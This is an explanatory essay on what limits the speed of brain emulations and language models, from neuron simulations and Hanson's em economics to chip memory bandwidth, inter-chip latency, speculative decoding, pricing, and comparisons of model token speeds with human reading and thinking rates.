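In principle, a network could grow without slowing down if the machine grew too. Kauth and colleagues tested this by giving each board 1,929 neurons, and the speed stayed near 20 times real time as the cluster grew from 8 to 30 boards. But each board sends every spike to every other board, so the traffic each one handles grows with the whole network. Kauth and colleagues expect that a very large machine would need to send spikes more selectively.

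Budgets explain much of the remaining slowness of brain simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom found that most large simulations of their time ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology, and they attributed this to research practice more than to any inherent limit. Researchers tend to choose the largest model that their computer can finish in an acceptable time. In an extreme case, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses on 27 processors in 2005. One simulated second took 50 days, more than four million times slower than real time. Running the simulation in real time would have required over 100 million such processors, even if the work had divided perfectly among them. Izhikevich saved memory by regenerating the connections whenever the program needed them, a method that would not work for reproducing the particular wiring of a real brain.

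The most detailed large brain simulation so far ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covered a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on a machine with 158,976 nodes. It modeled each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that one second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, while simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

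Fugaku has 7.6 million cores, so the run had little more than one neuron per core. More cores would therefore make it much faster only if programmers split individual neurons between cores. Arkhipov also said that a monkey brain with six billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. If the computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, that simulation would run about 20,000 times slower than real time.

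### What speed would cost

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson expects an em's hardware cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, because a brain's neurons all work in parallel. Suppose each processor simulates 1,000 neurons in turn. With twice as many processors, each simulates only 500, so every step takes half as long. The em then runs twice as fast on hardware that costs twice as much.

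A brain emulation, or em, needs the same amount of memory at any speed, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost, and very little after that, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed.

In the simulations of the square millimetre, speed did not rise in proportion to the hardware. Quadrupling the supercomputer nodes from three to twelve made the 2018 simulation less than twice as fast and raised the energy per synaptic event by 70%. In 2021, going from one server node to two increased the speed by about a quarter. The Graphcore system slowed down when it grew.

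These results don't refute Hanson, because the model is so small. The Graphcore system has only 13 neurons per core, while a human brain emulated on the same cores would have about 15 million on each. The emulation's owner could add a great many processors before communication began to dominate, and until then cost and speed would rise together. But the speed at which this stops depends on the shortest possible step, and in the digital systems built so far it is somewhere between 20 and 100 times real time.

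Hanson's estimate that an emulation could run a million times faster than a brain allows 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits per firing. In the chapter *Scales*, he compares the 15 nanoseconds those cycles take with the 20 milliseconds or more that a real neuron usually takes to react. He adds that energy and cooling costs could lower the speed. But the simulators repeat their calculation every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 200 times in those 20 milliseconds. If each repetition took 15 nanoseconds, the emulation would run just under 7,000 times faster than a brain. To run a million times faster with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a machine would have to finish each step in a tenth of a nanosecond. That is less than one clock cycle of any processor on sale, so the stall in clock rates would be the limit at such speeds.

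Very fast ems would also be expensive, even if Hanson is right that cost is proportional to speed. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he points out that an em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as one at human speed. A million of these fast ems would therefore cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems.

### Small bodies and small communities

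Hanson expects brain emulations to run at up to about a thousand times human speed, well below the maximum he thinks possible. He also expects the economy to double perhaps every month, and a month would feel like 83 years to an emulation running at that speed.

An em's speed would affect what kind of body suits it. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson observes that human arms and legs naturally take a fraction of a second to swing, about as long as human reactions take. Faster reactions would take more resources and rarely help. Smaller bodies swing faster, so they suit faster minds, and an em running at a thousand times human speed would feel natural controlling a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weak to it and wind strong. If it were 1.7 millimetres tall, a fall from its own height would take 19 thousandths of a second, which would feel like 19 seconds.

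An em in a virtual world could have a body of any size, but the world would have to run as fast as the em. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses in real time takes several hundred trillion operations a second. At a thousand times human speed, each separate environment would need several hundred quadrillion, which is about the full capacity of the Fugaku supercomputer. The emulation itself would need far more, at least 10^21 operations a second.

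Fast ems would also have to live close together to talk without noticeable delay. Hanson writes that they can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. A person who reacts in a tenth of a second could meet someone 15,000 kilometres away, since light can make the round trip in that time. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 kilometres, the size of a city. At a million times human speed, it is 15 metres. If two ems running at a thousand times human speed were on opposite sides of the Atlantic, 6,000 kilometres apart, each would wait at least 40 seconds of its own time for a reply.

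Emulations that often talk to each other would also benefit from running at similar speeds. An emulation that briefly needed to think faster might be able to do so cheaply, because its hardware could absorb some extra heat before it needed more cooling. A longer change in speed would mean moving to different hardware.

### How fast the first emulations might be

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time. They assumed that computing power would be scarce and that researchers would, as usual, build the largest model their computers could handle.

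In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. No one has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. If hardware keeps improving while scientists collect the data, they may have computing power to spare by the time they have a complete scan, and the first emulated person could think faster than the original from the start.

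If very simple neurons were enough, the hardware might almost exist already. The four Graphcore chips draw about 290 watts while simulating one square millimetre, so 270,000 copies, enough for the neurons of a human cortex, would take about 1.1 million chips and 80 megawatts. Only about half of a neuron's synapses come from within its own square millimetre, so twice that is more realistic. Such an emulation would use as much power as a large AI data centre and might run 10 to 20 times faster than a person, if the links between the copies did not slow it down.

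An emulation would run much more slowly if it needed neurons as detailed as those in the mouse simulation. By simple proportion, a human cortex simulated in that much detail would run about 75,000 times slower than real time on Fugaku, even if it fitted into the machine's memory. The amount of detail a mind requires therefore matters far more to the speed of the first emulations than any likely change in clock rates.

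## What limits the speed of a language model

Simulated brains and language models do very different calculations, but the same delays slow both. Their chips spend much of their time fetching data and waiting for messages from other chips, and a faster clock does little to shorten either delay.

### Why tokens come one at a time

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through its layers in order. In each layer, the attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and the model then multiplies the result by more of its weights. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

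The next pass can't start until the program has chosen a token, because that token is part of the pass's input. After "The capital of", for example, the model's continuation depends on whether the program picks "France" or "Peru". Within a pass, each layer needs the output of the one before it, so a model with 80 layers has to run 80,000 layers in sequence to write 1,000 tokens. Models that reason before they answer write out their reasoning as tokens, so the same limit applies to their thinking.

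Reading is much less serial than writing. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process all the prompt's tokens together at each layer. Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes only about as many sequential steps as generating one new token.

### What a forward pass waits for

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Its weights fill 140 gigabytes, and every forward pass uses all of them. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so reading the weights once takes 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, which an H100 can do in 0.14 milliseconds. The chip needs 300 times as long to fetch the weights as to use them. (A real H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least two.)

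Because the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of the pass, the chip can serve other users almost without slowing down. After fetching a weight, the chip can apply it to about 300 users' tokens before the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calls this the optimal number of requests to process together when a model runs on a single chip. With fewer users, each token costs more but is not produced any faster.

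The longer the text, the more data the chips have to read for each new token. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the results it computed for every earlier token and reads them again in each pass. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, its chips have to read 36 gigabytes of stored results for each new token, plus 244 gigabytes of weights. One read of the weights serves all users at once, but each user's results have to be read separately. With more than seven users with texts this long, the results take longer to read than the weights.

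Spreading the model over several chips lets them read their shares of the weights at the same time. But each chip then has only part of the result of each multiplication, and the chips have to add up their parts before they can go on. Each exchange takes the time needed to send the data, plus a fixed delay that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one common way of combining results inside a machine with eight H100s. A model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer would spend 9.6 milliseconds per token on that delay alone, which limits it to about 100 tokens a second.

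Clock rate affects these times only indirectly. A chip's arithmetic speed is its clock rate times the number of operations it does per cycle, but arithmetic rarely limits a fast model's speed. If Nvidia doubled the H100's clock rate without changing its memory or links, reading the 140 gigabytes would still take 42 milliseconds.

### Splitting a multiplication over many chips

Erdil credits Jacob Steinhardt with a calculation from 2022 that made much higher speeds look possible. It starts by cutting each grid of weights into square tiles and giving each tile to a different chip. Suppose a tile has m rows and m columns, and the chips process b tokens at once, from different users. For each multiplication, a chip then has to:

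- do 2m²b arithmetic operations
- move 2m² + 4mb bytes to or from its memory, for the weights, the inputs and the results
- exchange 4mb bytes with other chips

If the chip can do all three at once, the multiplication takes as long as the slowest of them. Smaller tiles reduce the time for all three, but arithmetic time falls fastest. Below a certain tile size, the chip finishes its arithmetic early and has to wait for data, so that size is the smallest that keeps the chip fully busy.

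When the links between chips are fast enough not to matter, the best choice is to make b equal to m. The chip then does 2m³ operations and moves 6m² bytes. If it can do C operations and move M bytes per second, the two take equal time when m = 3C/M, and one multiplication takes:

time = 2m³ ÷ C = 54C² ÷ M³

Each second, an A100 can do 312 trillion operations and move about 2 trillion bytes. At those rates, the tiles are 468 weights on a side and each multiplication takes 0.66 microseconds. Realistic links raise this to about 1.2 microseconds. In practice, chips also reach only 30 to 50% of their rated speed, and each exchange has a fixed delay of around 1.5 microseconds. Together these bring the total to 4 or 5 microseconds.

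Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, does 160 large multiplications in a row for each token, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read one word, roughly 350 times as long. The model's width does not affect this estimate, because the owner of a wider model can use more chips. For models of about Chinchilla's size, this speed requires 512 to 2,048 A100s by this calculation, which together serve hundreds of users.

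The owner can make the model faster by letting the chips' arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time. Suppose the side of each tile and the size of each batch both shrink by a factor of k. Each chip then has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do but 1/k² as much data to move, so it finishes in 1/k² of the time and its arithmetic circuits are busy for only 1/k of that time. The model needs k² times as many chips for 1/k² as long, so each pass costs the same, but it serves 1/k as many users, so each token costs k times as much. With k = 2, the model runs four times faster at twice the cost per token.

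This trade-off is very favorable, but it can't continue for long. At k = 10, the rule would cut the 0.7 milliseconds to 7 microseconds, which would allow more than 140,000 tokens a second. However, changing the tile size doesn't reduce the fixed delay of 1.5 microseconds for each multiplication. Over 160 multiplications, these delays add up to 0.24 milliseconds, so the model could not exceed about 4,000 tokens a second even if reading and arithmetic took no time.

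### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

According to Erdil, companies were not already serving models at such speeds because the delay per exchange grows with the number of chips involved.

With N chips arranged in a square grid, each sum involves a row or column of √N chips. If the chips in a row form a ring, partial sums travel around it once to be added up, and the total travels around it again to reach every chip. That takes 2(√N − 1) hops from chip to chip. Erdil estimates that each hop takes 1 microsecond on Nvidia hardware with the lowest-delay method available.

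The time per token then has two parts. Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and let S be the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the time per hop:

time per token = 2S(√N − 1) + R/N

Adding chips shortens the second part and lengthens the first. For the model with 70 billion weights, R is 42.4 milliseconds. It has 80 layers with four exchanges each, so S is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds.

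| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 ms | 10.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 ms | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

The fastest setup has 26 chips, and a richer owner could not buy more speed by adding a 27th. To find this point for any model, set the slope of the formula to zero, which gives N = (R/S)^(2/3). Putting that back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token, as long as R is greater than S:

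minimum time = 3 × S^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2S

With the numbers above, N is 26.0 and the minimum is 4.26 milliseconds. An H100 goes through about 7.5 million clock cycles in that time.

Steinhardt's estimate for a model of similar size was one-sixth as long, mainly because it assumed a constant delay per exchange. On a ring-based machine with 512 chips, each exchange would take 43 microseconds rather than 1.5, and the exchanges alone would take nearly 14 milliseconds per token.

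The ring exaggerates the penalty for very large machines, because the machines can add up results in pairs instead, so that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. But starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software, and starting a calculation on the chip takes another 4. Erdil's fuller model, which includes these delays and the time to send the data, gives a top speed of 152 tokens a second for an 8-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model on 24 H100s. This is about half of what the simple formula gives for the same version. In 2024, the fastest company serving this model on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens a second.

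The simple formula also predicts that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, if developers add layers in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights, as they roughly do. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The fastest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the smallest model by the square root would give 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

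Faster memory raises speed only modestly, because speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. In Erdil's fuller model, three generations of Nvidia chips raised the 8-bit language model's top speed by less than half, from 105 tokens a second on V100s to 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. The best setup needed 102 V100s but only 24 H100s, so newer chips also made a given speed much easier to reach.

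### What faster links could do

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Efficient LLM Inference*. They used their own performance model, LIMINAL, to estimate how fast existing and future hardware could generate text if engineers removed every avoidable delay. On 128 hypothetical chips based on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, an 8-bit language model with 70 billion weights would reach about 2,100 tokens a second, nearly 14 times Erdil's top speed for H100s.

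Each of these hypothetical chips reads 4 terabytes a second from its memory, only slightly more than an H100, so most of the difference comes from the links. Davies and colleagues assume that 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds, based on specialised equipment that engineers have demonstrated, whereas Erdil's simple formula gives about 21 microseconds. His figures describe the hardware and software that companies could buy at the time, while LIMINAL's describe what better links would allow. Both models lead to the same conclusion about what takes up the time.

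Fast links also affect how much faster memory would help. Davies and colleagues considered a chip that keeps weights in its own fast memory and reads 512 bytes per clock cycle in each of 128 sections, or 117 terabytes a second. This read speed depends directly on the clock rate, which the figures imply is about 1.8 gigahertz. With 128 such chips working on each layer, reading all 70 gigabytes of weights would take only about 5 microseconds. The exchanges between chips, at three per layer and 1.5 microseconds each, would take 360 microseconds in total. Doubling the clock rate would halve the reading time but leave the exchange time almost unchanged.

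That is why Davies and colleagues call for exchanges that take about 1 microsecond or less. Under their assumptions, 240 exchanges per token limit the model to 2,800 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast memory. To write 10,000 tokens a second, the model would have to complete each exchange in about 0.4 microseconds, even if everything else took no time. The speed of light does not rule this out, because a signal can travel more than 80 metres in 0.4 microseconds. The delay comes mostly from the switches and software that handle the messages.

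Davies and colleagues expect near-future hardware to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for large models with long texts. They conclude that speeds of 10,000 or more will require smaller models, shorter texts or ways to write several tokens at once. Their calculations leave out software delays, so real systems will probably be slower on the same hardware. Arithmetic hardly limits the highest speeds, since with few users the arithmetic circuits do useful work at most 1% of the time.

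### Making each pass shorter

Engineers can speed up a model by making each forward pass shorter or by getting more tokens from each pass. Erdil's simple formula shows how much some of these changes would help the 70-billion-weight model, if its owner chose the best number of chips each time:

| Change | Time per pass | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 ms | 1 | 235 |
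| Memory twice as fast, or weights half as large | 3.2 ms | 1 | 308 |
| Half as many exchanges, or hops twice as fast | 2.8 ms | 1 | 362 |
| A small model drafts five tokens at a time | 9.4 ms, including drafting | 3.4 | 356 |

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to read, but may reduce the quality of the model's writing. Using half as many layers, each with twice as many weights, increases speed more because it halves the number of exchanges. This may also make the writing worse, since each layer builds on the results of earlier ones.

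Developers can also reduce the exchanges from four to two without removing layers, by running attention alongside a layer's other calculations, as Google's PaLM models did. Erdil calls this a minor gain in training but a significant one when the model is writing.

A sparse model also reduces reading. Part of each layer is divided into many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. When the chips serve a single user, they can skip the rest. Erdil's fuller model puts DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion weights, at 215 tokens a second on 14 H100s. It puts Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller but uses all its weights for every token, at 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s.

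This advantage shrinks when users share the chips, because their tokens need different experts. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random. The chips then read 3% of the experts for one token, about 64% for 32 tokens, and about 96% for 100. Each token still needs little arithmetic, so sparse models remain cheap to run for many users, but the chips have to read nearly all the experts in every pass. Davies and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 only 52 tokens a second on eight chips, compared with 86 for Llama 3.1 405B. Those speeds match what the chips could reach if they read nearly all the weights for every token, even with one user.

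The most expensive way to shorten a pass is to keep the weights on the same chips that do the arithmetic. GPUs store weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. The processor itself also contains a faster kind of memory, SRAM, but it takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs much more. Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, uses only SRAM. Each of its chips can read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only about 230 megabytes, so the 140-gigabyte model would need more than 600 of them.

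Groq arranges its chips as a production line, with different layers of the model on different chips. Erdil found that its service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips in 2024. This is about what his formula predicts, since Groq's memory is 24 times as fast and the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Most of the extra memory speed was wasted because the model still had to wait for messages between chips.

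Cerebras, another chip company, uses SRAM too, but also tries to reduce the time messages take. Manufacturers normally print many processors on a silicon disc about 30 centimetres wide and cut them apart. *Cerebras*, a commentary on the company, explains that the company leaves the disc whole and uses it as a single chip. Results can therefore travel between sections of the chip without leaving the silicon. Davies and colleagues estimate that a design like this could combine results across the whole disc in 0.8 microseconds.

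Their imagined disc holds only 11 gigabytes, so a large model would still need many of them. This limit may already affect how companies design models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on the launch, argues that OpenAI probably designed Sol to fit these chips. Its evidence is mostly timing, since OpenAI signed a deal with Cerebras in January 2026 and reportedly finished Sol's main training run in March.

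A single model can also run on both kinds of hardware. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cloud service that splits each model's work between GPUs and Cerebras chips, running each phase on the chip that suits it best. The companies are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second.

Chips with ordinary memory can also run language models at high speed. OpenAI's faster version of GPT-6 Astra runs on Blackwell GPUs, which don't rely on on-chip memory. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed and attributes the gain to better software for those chips. The standard speed was evidently far below what the hardware allowed.

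### Getting more tokens from each pass

A model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, because it can read them in parallel. Speculative decoding uses this to reduce the number of passes through the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model reads the whole draft in a single pass, which gives its probability for each drafted token. The program keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token. The small model then continues drafting from there.

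The program can use the small model's drafts without changing the quality of the text. Suppose the large model would write "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, while the small model drafts "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. The small model drafts "cat" too often, so the program accepts every "dog" but only three quarters of the "cat" drafts, and replaces the rest with "dog". The text then has "cat" in 60% of cases and "dog" in 40%, exactly as if the large model had written alone. In general, if the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gives it probability q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is greater than q. When it rejects a token, it chooses a replacement from the tokens that the small model drafts too rarely.

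If the program accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens from each pass of the large model is:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80% and five drafted tokens, the formula gives 3.4 tokens per pass. Speed rises by only about half, from 235 to 356 tokens a second, because the draft model also writes one token at a time. In the simple formula, a draft model with 8 billion weights takes about 1 millisecond per token, so drafting five tokens adds more than 5 milliseconds to the large model's 4.3.

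Larger models gain more from speculative decoding, since drafting takes a smaller share of the time. In Erdil's fuller model, at the same cost per token, it raises output by 66% for the 70-billion-weight model and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the program discards everything after the first rejection. At an acceptance rate of 80%, even an endless draft yields only five tokens per pass on average. The method therefore works best on predictable text, such as the routine parts of a computer program, where the small model can usually guess what the large one would write.

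Diffusion language models go further and don't write from left to right. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and fill in or revise many of them in each pass until the block is finished. A model that writes 1,000 tokens in 50 passes averages 20 tokens per pass. Each pass requires much more arithmetic than an ordinary one, but when there are few users, the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle.

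When a diffusion model chooses several tokens in the same pass, it can't base any of them on the others. A model filling two blanks with the name of an American city might choose "Los" for the first and "York" for the second, each reasonable by itself. More passes can help it avoid or correct such mistakes, but they also make it slower. Diffusion can remove steps that were serial only because the text was written in order, but not steps that the problem itself requires, such as lines of a proof that depend on earlier lines.

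Of these methods, only speculative decoding and diffusion reduce the number of passes, so they can be combined with any method that shortens each pass. Davies and colleagues expect that speeds above 10,000 tokens a second will require such a combination.

### What speed costs

Hardware that generates tokens quickly for one user could generate many more in total if it served many users. In Erdil's fuller model, the 8-bit language model with 70 billion weights and speculative decoding reaches at most 189 tokens a second, when 24 H100s serve one user. At 2 dollars an hour per chip, a million tokens cost about 70 dollars. If seven chips instead serve 136 users at 107 tokens a second each, a million tokens cost 27 cents. The single user's tokens arrive 1.8 times as fast but cost about 260 times as much.

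Most of that extra cost goes toward the last few per cent of speed. In the LIMINAL calculations, letting more users share a 128-chip machine lowers each user's speed by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, but raises the total output per watt nearly 30-fold. A company that wants a fast digital mind can therefore save a great deal by running many copies on the same hardware. The copies can work on different problems, since they only have to share the same weights.

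The type of hardware matters too. Davies and colleagues found that chips with only SRAM were up to ten times less efficient than GPUs at ordinary speeds, but their giant disc was at least ten times more efficient than GPUs at the highest speeds a GPU could reach on a small model. GPUs therefore suit customers who don't need a quick answer, but specialized hardware may be cheaper for those who want the fastest one possible.

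Under Steinhardt's rule, a company could double a model's speed for 1.4 times the cost. Erdil's comparison with the market in 2024 suggests a much steeper trade-off. The speeds companies offered made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of the output speed. At those speeds, generating text 1% faster would have cost about 3% more, compared with about 0.5% more under Steinhardt's rule.

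Current prices reflect the trade-off between speed and cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of 50 dollars per million output tokens, twice that for fast mode, and half for customers who accept slower processing.

Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which its *Fast mode* page describes as the same model in a faster configuration, with the same capabilities. When the company introduced it for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, customers paid six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 offered up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the standard price, or 80 dollars per million output tokens instead of 40, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Customers therefore pay a much smaller premium for speed, but prices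 also reflect competition and the supply of chips, so the cost of providing that speed may not have fallen as much.

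## Measured speeds of people and AI systems

A speed-up factor is a model's speed, in tokens per second, divided by a human speed. Companies can time their models to the millisecond, but published human speeds range from about 120 to more than 4,000 words a minute, depending on what the researchers counted.

### How fast people talk, read and think

People speak at 120 to 200 words a minute, and skilled readers read at 250 to 350, according to a 2009 review by the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton. In experiments with sped-up recordings, people still understood speech at twice the normal rate or more. Steinhardt based his forecast of AI speeds partly on this review. He used the middle of each range, 160 words for speaking and 300 for reading, and estimated about 400 for listening.

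None of these is a rate of thinking, so Steinhardt also used Korba's research on inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Inner speech is condensed. Someone who opens an empty fridge might think "milk, before six", but would need a full sentence to tell someone else that they should buy milk before the shop closes at six. Korba puts inner speech at about 380 condensed words a minute, equivalent to about 4,200 words a minute in full sentences. The second figure is less certain because it depends on how fully people spell out a thought.

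In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measure human speed in bits instead of words. They count the yes-or-no choices needed to single out what a person did from everything the person could have done in the same time. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability.

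Finger speed might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions manage similar rates. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second, and another learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second.

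The full list of tasks ranges from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45. Speech is listed at both 13 and 39, probably because the two calculations account differently for how predictable words are. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough figure even for the activities it covers.

It also leaves out any thinking that doesn't show in the result. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same as their figure for a whole person. That figure covers only the information that passes through the brain from input to output, and the brain processes far more than that internally.

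A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 2,250 words a minute. Its speed-up factor depends on the human rate:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed-up factor of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing (about 10 bits a second) | 120 | 19 |
| Speaking | 160 | 14 |
| Reading | 300 | 7.5 |
| Inner speech, condensed | 380 | 6 |
| Inner speech, spelled out | 4,200 | 0.5 |

Korba's two rates describe the same thoughts, but the model is six times faster than a person by one rate and half as fast by the other. Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute because most of the other rates he looked at were between 300 and 400. At four tokens for every three words, 380 words a minute is about 500 tokens a minute.

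The conversion from words to tokens is uncertain too. Steinhardt suspected that one and a half or two tokens per word would be more realistic, partly because models tend to use long words. At two tokens per word, a person would think at 760 tokens a minute, and the model would be four times as fast as a person instead of six.

### A forecast from 2023

In April 2023, Steinhardt and Lev McKinney timed the models then available, with McKinney running the tests. They asked each model to count upward from 1, cut it off after a set number of tokens between 100 and 1,900, and fitted a line relating the time taken to the number of tokens. The slope of the line gives the time per token, excluding the delay before the first token.

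GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, or about 370 words, almost exactly the human rate Steinhardt had chosen. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641 tokens a minute, about three times as many. By the time he published the results, GPT-4 had sped up to around 540 words a minute.

Steinhardt's median forecast was that large language models would process words five times as fast as people in 2030. He gave even odds that the figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. He expected growth in model size to slow processing, and better chips and software to speed it up. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He chose five partly because he expected users to benefit less from further speed increases beyond about that point.

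He also thought that anyone who wanted more speed could buy it. Under the rule for splitting multiplications over many chips, a company that accepts a fifth of the throughput gets 25 times the speed, which would turn a factor of five into 125. (His estimate that such models could do 1.8 million years of human-speed work depends on how many copies run at once.)

### Token speeds in 2026

The models that people use today have already passed his median:

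| System | Measured or announced | Tokens per second | Speed-up at 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | April 2023 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | August 2026 | about 54 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | November 2026 | 103 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 | 90 |
| Mercury 2 | July 2026 | 939 | 113 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | August 2026 | 3,431 | 412 |

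OpenAI announced that Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Only a select group of customers could use the mode when OpenAI announced it. Nvidia puts the most popular AI agent tools at close to 60 tokens a second, about seven times human speed.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured Claude Fable 5.2's speed at 103 tokens a second in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Franzen reports that the model generates tokens up to 30% faster than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If its fast mode delivers the full 2.5-fold increase, it writes about 260 tokens a second, or 31 times human speed.

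Mercury 2, a diffusion model, was the fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July. It was more than twice as fast as the runner-up, HyperNova 60B, which generated 436 tokens a second.

The highest figure is for a small model, Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights. It ran on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory and exchange data on a schedule fixed in advance. Artificial Analysis gave the system 100,000 tokens of text to read and then timed its answers. At 3,431 tokens a second, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes about a second and a half. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need ten minutes to produce the same number. On a set of programming questions, Nvidia itself measured a median of 4,767 tokens a second, which is 572 times the human speed.

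StorageReview points out that Nvidia's comparison with its rivals was uneven. Artificial Analysis tested the Groq system on a private connection before its release, while the competing figures came from live services. A busy public service might be slower.

Ordinary service still falls within Steinhardt's range of half to 20 times human speed, and 2030 is years away. His figure of 125 times also looks reachable, because a leading model now runs at up to 90 times human speed for customers with access to its fastest mode.

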